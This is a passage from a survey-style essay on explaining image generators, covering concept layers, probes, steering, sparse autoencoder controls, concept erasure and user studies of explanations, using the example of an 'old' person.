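The labels used to train the concept "old" determine what it means. Ismail and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on labels by swapping those of two artists in the training data. When they then switched on the Thomas Kinkade concept, the model generated images in the style of Van Gogh. They present such mismatches as a way to debug the model, since they point to the faulty labels, but someone has to notice them first. The error would be much harder to see if the labels came from an age classifier that mistakes tired faces for old ones.

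Using another model to supply labels saves work but reduces accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 67% with labels from CLIP and 86% with labels from supervised classifiers. No good general-purpose model exists to label proteins. Human labelling may take less work than it seems, since Ismail and colleagues matched their GAN's full steerability with labels for only about 20% of the pictures.

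For Steerling-8B, language models produced both the list of concepts and the labels for 11 billion passages. In a blind test, people saw a concept's characteristic words and rated how well possible names fit them, from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names are meaningful, but it is less informative about whether the labels on individual passages are right. Those labels were judged by a lenient standard, which counted a concept as correctly assigned if it was at least minimally present.

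A fixed list also can't explain attributes that nobody thought to include. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a sparse autoencoder's learned features and adds a layer of user-chosen concepts, using labels from CLIP. *CASL* also ties learned features to chosen concepts but doesn't add a concept layer to the generator. With both methods, someone must still suspect that an attribute such as age matters before the method can name it.

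### One layer, many denoising steps

In a GAN, the concept layer gives "old" one value per picture, but in the diffusion model by Ismail and colleagues, it computes a new value every time the denoiser runs. The layer's training loss is smallest when ĉ equals the true probability of "old" given the noisy state x_t. For the two-image example with m = 1, a perfectly trained layer would therefore output about 0.56 at step 475 and 0.88 at step 259 for an average state on the way to "old". Plotting these values over the whole run would show when the person's age settled.

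The concept layer's values would not show why a concept appears in the image. The layer's input is the noisy state, so a high value at step 259 may only reflect a face that earlier steps have already formed. The layer also isn't a complete bottleneck in a U-Net, because the skip connections bypass it. This may be one reason interventions succeeded less often in the diffusion model than in the GAN.

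In the diffusion model that Kulkarni and colleagues modified, the concept layer acts only below step 400 of 1,000, after the first 60% of the run. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ_t is about 0.195 at that point. In the two-image example, the average "old" state already has a 62% chance of ending as "old" if m = 1 and a 99% chance if m = 3. The layer can therefore describe or reverse an attribute that changes much of the picture, but it starts too late to have initially determined that attribute.

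*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a concept layer inside the network suits single-step generators such as GANs better than multi-step ones. Its method, CBDiffuse, instead adds concept channels to the noisy state in the compressed space where denoising takes place. The paper reports better control than earlier methods on pictures of faces and birds. With a channel for age, one could follow "old" from pure noise to the finished picture without matching features between steps, though labels and leakage would still limit what that channel means.

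The problem is smaller for Steerling-8B. In its benchmark runs, it fixes one token per denoising step and doesn't revise it within the block, so the concept contributions at that step can be tied to the choice of that token. An image model adjusts the whole picture at every step, so no single step fixes one part of the output in the same way.

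## How the explanations are tested and where they disagree

When a concept layer outputs 0.9 for "old" and the picture shows an old person, someone might say that the person is old because the value was high. People make similar statements about latent directions, sparse features and circuits. Such a statement can contain up to four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

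| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Reading: an internal state shows whether the picture has the concept | Train a simple classifier (a probe) on the state and check its accuracy on new pictures |
| Steering: changing the state changes the concept in the output | Change the state, keep the prompt and noise fixed, and judge the new picture |
| Use: the model ordinarily produces the concept through this state | Give the state the value it has in another ordinary run and see whether the concept follows |
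| Understanding: the explanation helps people understand the model | Ask people to predict new outputs, and compare them with people who received no explanation or an uninformative one |

The reading test is easy to pass. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle read any attribute from them. If a simple probe succeeds, the information is in an accessible form, but the rest of the network may ignore it.

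### A state that the model does not use

A small invented network shows how a state can pass the tests for reading and steering and fail the one for use. The starting noise sets two internal states, A and B. Both are 1 in runs that produce an old person and 0 in runs that produce a young one. The rest of the network computes

score = B + max(0, A − 1)

and draws an old person if the score is at least 1. As a causal graph, the noise has arrows to A and B, and each of these has an arrow to age. The arrow from A does nothing unless A exceeds 1.

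| Run | A | B | Score | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | Old |
| Young, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | Young |
| Young, with A raised to 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Old |
| Young, with A from the old run | 1 | 0 | 0 | Young |
| Old, with A from the young run | 0 | 1 | 1 | Old |
| Old, with B from the young run | 1 | 0 | 0 | Young |

A predicts age perfectly, and raising it to 2 makes a young person look old. But A never exceeds 1 in an ordinary run, so the model determines age through B alone. Swapping the values of A between ordinary runs shows that A doesn't affect age in them, which a strong edit such as raising A to 2 would hide.

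Exchanging values can also miss a state that the model uses. Suppose a network has three copies of a state and draws an old person if at least two of them are 1. If all three start at 1, or all three start at 0, changing one copy doesn't affect the picture, but changing two at once does. So when exchanging a single feature leaves the picture unchanged, that is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant, especially in a network as redundant as a denoiser.

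Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its own directions for "smile" and "anime" with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders. The cosine similarities were close to zero, meaning that the two methods had found nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept. This can happen if, for example, a smile depends on the sum of two activations. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then increase it equally, so either can be used for editing.

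Steering can even produce things that the model doesn't ordinarily draw. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers optimised a vector on images containing a combination of concepts, then added it during generation to reach combinations that a prompt might miss. Success shows what the model can draw with help, but doesn't show how it draws a person when nobody intervenes.

### When reading works better than steering

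Sparse features in diffusion models are much better for reading concepts than for steering the output. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests four existing types of sparse autoencoder for removing objects from pictures, three on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL Turbo. The features located the objects well. But suppressing an object by giving its features negative values led to visible flaws, such as grey blobs, in 43–61% of the pictures, as judged by a vision-language model, compared with 1–2% without any edit. At a typical edit strength, 19–84% of the activation values fell outside their ordinary distribution, much like A in the invented network.

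They then used the features only as detectors. Wherever a feature indicated the object, they replaced the activations at and next to that location with activations from parts of the same image where the detector found no object. The rate of flaws fell to 8–22.5%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate for removal stayed about the same with two of the autoencoders and rose from 78% to 94% with the third. On SDXL Turbo, both editing methods removed the object in only about 14% of cases.

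For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this is good evidence that the features mark the right places and that the activations there matter. It is weaker evidence about the features themselves, because each replacement changes the whole activation, including whatever the features don't describe.

The comparison also depended on who judged the pictures. In a sample of 150 images, the majority of 18 annotators saw flaws in 91% of the pictures edited with one of the autoencoders, while the vision-language model found flaws in 40%. For unedited pictures, the figures were 0% and 10%. The model therefore probably understated the damage caused by editing.

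### Random directions and untrained networks

An edit that makes someone look older is informative only if a comparable random edit doesn't. For a latent direction, the obvious comparison is a random vector of the same length. In experiments by Haas and colleagues, such vectors made only minor changes. For sparse features, a fair control changes the same number of randomly chosen features by the same amounts.

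Whole dictionaries need controls too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) first tested four leading types of autoencoder on synthetic data with known true features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The researchers then used real activations to compare trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature vectors or the activity pattern was constrained to random values.

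| Test | Trained autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that an interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence that the autoencoder has discovered the network's own units. The relevant number is the difference between that score and the control's, which is 0.03 here. The results don't prove that trained features are meaningless, since each baseline freezes only part of the autoencoder at random values.

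Another test is to randomise the network being explained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can produce features that score about as well as features from a fully trained model. The paper suggests this may happen because the input already has a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or because the random network creates or amplifies such a structure.

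The first reason applies to pictures. Near the end of denoising, the noisy state already contains white hair, so even an untrained layer might yield a feature that responds to it. That feature would pass the reading test but reveal nothing about what the model had learned.

Paulo and Belrose found that their dictionaries differed between training runs, and that features which appeared in only one run were often quite interpretable. A clear name is therefore not evidence that a feature will reappear in another run, and a single run probably misses other features that are just as easy to name.

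### What else an edit changes

The more an edit for age changes other attributes, the less it supports the claim that the edited state represents age in particular.

An average can hide a large side effect. Suppose an edit meant to change "old" changes that score by 2, changes the score for glasses by 2 and leaves nine other scores unchanged. The average side effect is 0.2, so a measure such as the Editing Precision Ratio in *CASL* gives an excellent 10, although the edit changes glasses as much as age. It is better to report the change in each attribute separately, as well as the largest unwanted change.

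Damage to related concepts can exceed the intended effect. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, judge methods for removing concepts by whether the target disappears, whether other concepts survive, and whether the removal withstands prompts designed to defeat it. They used their method to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL and measured how often CLIP recognised the requested style:

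| Requested style | Original model | After removing Van Gogh | After removing Van Gogh and Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 72% | 68% |
| Monet | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Picasso | 100% | 58% | 92% |
| Warhol | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing Van Gogh alone affected Picasso more than Van Gogh, which suggests that the edit had not isolated weights specific to Van Gogh. The damage to Picasso was also inconsistent, since it was much smaller when the method removed two artists. An older method left Picasso at 98% but only reduced Van Gogh to 86%.

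Edits to sparse features can have similar side effects, since related concepts often share features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature. This made it easier to decide what to edit and made removal more accurate, especially when several objects were removed in sequence. But in the study of visible flaws, *SAEmnesia*'s edits still damaged about half the pictures.

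### When the pictures no longer show a concept

Developers try to erase concepts such as a celebrity's likeness or an artist's style from their models. Erasure is a useful test case because people often conclude that a model no longer contains a concept when it is missing from the pictures. *TRACE* (2025) distinguishes two standards. By an output standard, a word has been erased if replacing it with a neutral placeholder barely changes the model's pictures. Complete erasure also requires that the model have no distinguishable representation of the word at any point during generation.

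Suppose a developer erases the concept "old" from a model and generates 1,000 pictures from the prompt "an old person", and a judge finds nobody old in them. If the judge makes no mistakes, the true share of pictures showing an old person is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is a strong result for that prompt and sampler, but a probe might still detect age in the model's activations. The judge may also be wrong. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives examples of pictures that have similar classifier scores but differ in how much of the erased concept people can see.

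Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoiding a concept from removing it. A model that avoids a concept steers towards something else and may keep its knowledge of the concept, whereas removal makes the model unlikely to generate the concept at all. Seven erasure methods looked similarly successful with ordinary prompts, as a classifier recognised the erased concept in fewer than 5% of pictures. More demanding tests revealed differences between the methods, and some that passed one test failed another.

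More thorough erasure also did more damage to unrelated concepts. These stayed recognisable in 52–60% of pictures for three methods that were generally among the more resistant, compared with 70–75% for the other four. A developer who checked only the erased concept would miss this damage.

Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, found that three methods that succeeded on text prompts did not succeed in image editing. They conclude that the concepts remain in the weights. That seems too strong, because an editing model also receives a picture, which may supply some of the information. They argue more convincingly that when a request includes an unacceptable concept, a method should still preserve everything else the user asked for.

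*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models edited with six erasure methods, covering 13 concepts. Many edited models still responded to internal features associated with an erased object, far more than to matched random features. The models showed little response for most artistic styles and copyrighted concepts.

This is evidence about steering, and Shi and colleagues claim no more than that. The features come from the original model, so the test itself supplies information about the concept. An edited model might assemble the concept from that information instead of having retained it. A negative result is also limited, since it covers only the features and strengths the researchers tried.

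Judging whether an internal trace is left over from an erased concept requires a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers. They trained ten networks without one class of photographs and compared them with networks that had supposedly unlearned that class. They measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two networks internally arrange the same pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

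| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Average similarity to the ten retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.58 |
| Another network trained without the class | 0% | 0.80 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.60 |

Every unlearned network in the table had forgotten the class, judging by its outputs. But the retrained networks were closer internally to another retrained network than to any of the unlearned ones. Yong and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can give identical outputs while their internal representations differ.

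Some internal differences are harmless, such as a rescaling of the activations that the next layer's weights cancel out. CKA ignores that change, but a low score doesn't show what information remains. Yong and colleagues therefore also tested how easily the networks relearned the class, and found that mismatches were associated with a risk of recovering it.

For "old", the equivalent comparison would require training several text-to-image models without any old people, which would be very expensive. Even those models might have features for white hair and wrinkled skin, learned from other pictures. So if a probe finds age in a model after erasure, it can be true both that the model no longer draws old people from this prompt and that age is still readable inside it. These findings conflict only if someone takes either one to cover everything the model can do.

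### What people learn from an explanation

An explanation could be faithful without helping people predict what the model will do. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people predict generated text. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles or gave medical suggestions, and explained how it had done so. Annotators then took new inputs to which the explanation applied and checked whether the outputs contained the details the explanation would lead a reader to expect. The share that did, called precision, was 0.81–0.89 for summaries but only 0.51–0.59 for medical suggestions.

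They also measured generality, which is how varied the inputs covered by an explanation are. An explanation that holds for only one article can be perfectly precise and still not help with the next one. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.20–0.26 for medical suggestions.

A similar test for our example would give people an explanation of the old person and ask how many of 100 pictures from "a tired person" will show someone old. If the true number is 40, people who answer 35 have a better model of the generator than people who answer 15. One group should receive an uninformative explanation, because any explanation might make people pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

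There is little research of this kind on image generators. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 artists and hobbyists. Ten said beforehand that they understood how such tools work internally, but misconceptions were widespread. Five thought the AI searches for online images and combines them, and another five thought it retrieves results from an existing dataset.

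After a short illustrated tutorial, 16 of the 17 participants said it had helped them understand text-to-image generation. They also reported slightly less confusion with the tutorial than when experimenting on their own (2.33 against 2.68 on a five-point scale). But Liu and colleagues did not measure performance, and the tutorial explained image generation in general, not the internal features or trajectory of a particular picture. Some participants still preferred to experiment because they felt guidance could limit their creativity.

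The pilot study in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* came closer to testing an explanation of a denoising process. Eight people used an interface that showed which regions each word attended to at each step. Their ratings were positive, and most could identify the phases marked on the timeline. These tasks tested whether people could read the display, which is easier than predicting another picture. The paper warns that users may take the maps as proof of causation. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), an older study with 56 participants, compared an interactive explanation of Stable Diffusion with a blog post. Its quiz was deliberately easy, to screen out people who hadn't used the tools.

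People's own reports are a poor substitute for such tests. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding explanations written by a language model to standard explanatory charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. A fluent but false explanation might do the same. None of these studies tested whether learning about a latent direction, a sparse feature or a circuit helps anyone predict what an image generator will draw, so the claim that explanations improve understanding remains largely untested for those that take the most computation.

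### The trade-offs

The kinds of explanation differ in more than accuracy, since each answers a different question about the old person.

| Explanation | Question answered | Access needed | One image or whole model | Evidence of causation | Cost | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent directions | What internal change makes the person look older? | Activations or noisy states | Usually many images of one kind, at one layer | Good for steering, weak for use | Low | The direction also carries glasses or gender |
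| Sparse features | Which learned units are active, and where? | Activations | One image, with names based on many | Moderate if edits stay within the ordinary range | High to train, low to apply | A convincing name for an unstable feature |
| Circuits | What made a feature active? | Weights and activations | One image at one step | Fairly good for use, but approximate | Very high | Treating a partial graph as complete |
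| Trajectories | When did age settle? | Noisy states and control of the sampler | One image, or an average over many | Good for timing, weak for the component responsible | Moderate, with many completions | Confusing when age settles with when a new prompt can still change it |
| Output attributes | How often do old people appear, and which wording changes that? | Prompts and pictures | A prompt or the whole model | Good for wording, none for mechanism | Low to moderate | Errors by the judge, or attributes nobody counted |
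| Concept layers | What value does the model assign to "old"? | Ability to train or modify the model | Both | Direct for what passes through the layer | High, including labels | Leakage, or age in the unnamed channel |

The table's entries for causation describe what a careful study can achieve. A circuit graph that hasn't been tested by intervening in the original model, for example, supports much weaker causal claims than those entries describe. The effort required also depends on what already exists, because someone who downloads a trained dictionary can apply it to a picture in seconds.

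### Developers, users and auditors

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, lists requirements that have become more important with generative models. Explanations should help people verify outputs, see how uncertain those outputs are, and trace the data and models behind them. People should also be able to choose what is explained, because an image contains too much detail to explain in full. Schneider adds practical limits, such as cost and security, to older requirements such as faithfulness and plausibility (whether an explanation is understandable and convincing to its audience).

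A developer who wants fewer old people in generated pictures most needs a faithful explanation, because one that is merely plausible may lead to the wrong repair. Counting the old people in pictures from several prompts and guidance settings is an easy first step, and may show that the sampler is responsible. If the counts suggest that the network is responsible, trajectories and features can narrow the search. Before relying on a feature, the developer should test whether the model ordinarily uses it, because a repair that depends on extreme activations may fail or damage other pictures.

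The person who typed "a photo of a person" mostly wants to know whether the wording mattered and how to get a different result. Letting them change a word and rerun the model from the same noise is likely to help more than a list of 300 features. It also addresses a mistake Liu and colleagues observed: people blamed their own prompts for unexpected results and overlooked the model's limits and randomness. A few more pictures from the same prompt would show how much the output varies by chance.

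Auditors often can't choose their method because, as Schneider notes, outsiders can't inspect the internals or training data of the most widely used commercial systems. This rules out many kinds of explanation. Auditors can still count attributes in the outputs, and other people can verify the counts if the auditor publishes the prompts, the judge and the uncertainty. But counts don't meet Schneider's requirement of lineage, which means tracing an outcome to the data, companies and processes behind it. An auditor trying to find out whether a service secretly adds "old" to some prompts would learn more from the service's logs than from its activations.

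More disclosure can also cause harm. In a study of price negotiations that Schneider describes, people asked a language model for its decision criteria and then exploited them. A company might reasonably give an auditor details that it withholds from the public, although it could also use the risk of exploitation as an excuse for secrecy.

### One target or a connected account

One view is that outputs should come first, because people see them and can use them to compare models with different designs. Internal methods also depend on outputs, since showing that a feature matters for age requires someone to judge whether the generated person looks older, whereas comparing outputs doesn't depend on internal methods in the same way.

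The argument for putting internals first is that output tests cover only the prompts someone tried. The forgetting experiments show that systems with the same visible behaviour can differ inside, and those differences may matter under other conditions. A correct account of the mechanism would be more useful than another thousand images to someone who wants to repair a model or predict its behaviour on new prompts. The argument for always putting the trajectory first is weaker, since a one-step generator doesn't have one, but in a model with many steps the trajectory can show where to look for the mechanism.

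Others want an account that connects the targets. *DreamReader* offers a single method for intervening in the text encoder, the denoiser, the noisy states and the decoder. To explain the old person this way, a researcher would first measure how often the prompt produces old people, then find when this person's age settled, identify the features active at that time, and trace what activated them. The researcher would then change those features and count how often the people in the output become younger.

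Evidence from one part of such an account can reveal errors in another. If repeated completions show that age was settled by step 700, a feature that first becomes active later, at step 300, can't have settled it, however well the feature predicts wrinkles. If suppressing a feature changes one face but not the share of old people in 1,000 pictures, the feature may explain that face without explaining the model's general tendency.

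Connecting the parts also compounds what each one leaves out. Suppose a feature accounts for half of the difference in apparent age, and its circuit graph accounts for 46% of what activated it, the average that Mazur and colleagues found for image features. If the effects add, the named sources explain about 23% of the difference, which may still be enough to find a useful repair. For someone who only wants to know whether "tired" makes old people more common in the images, tracing these sources adds little to a well-designed comparison of two prompts.
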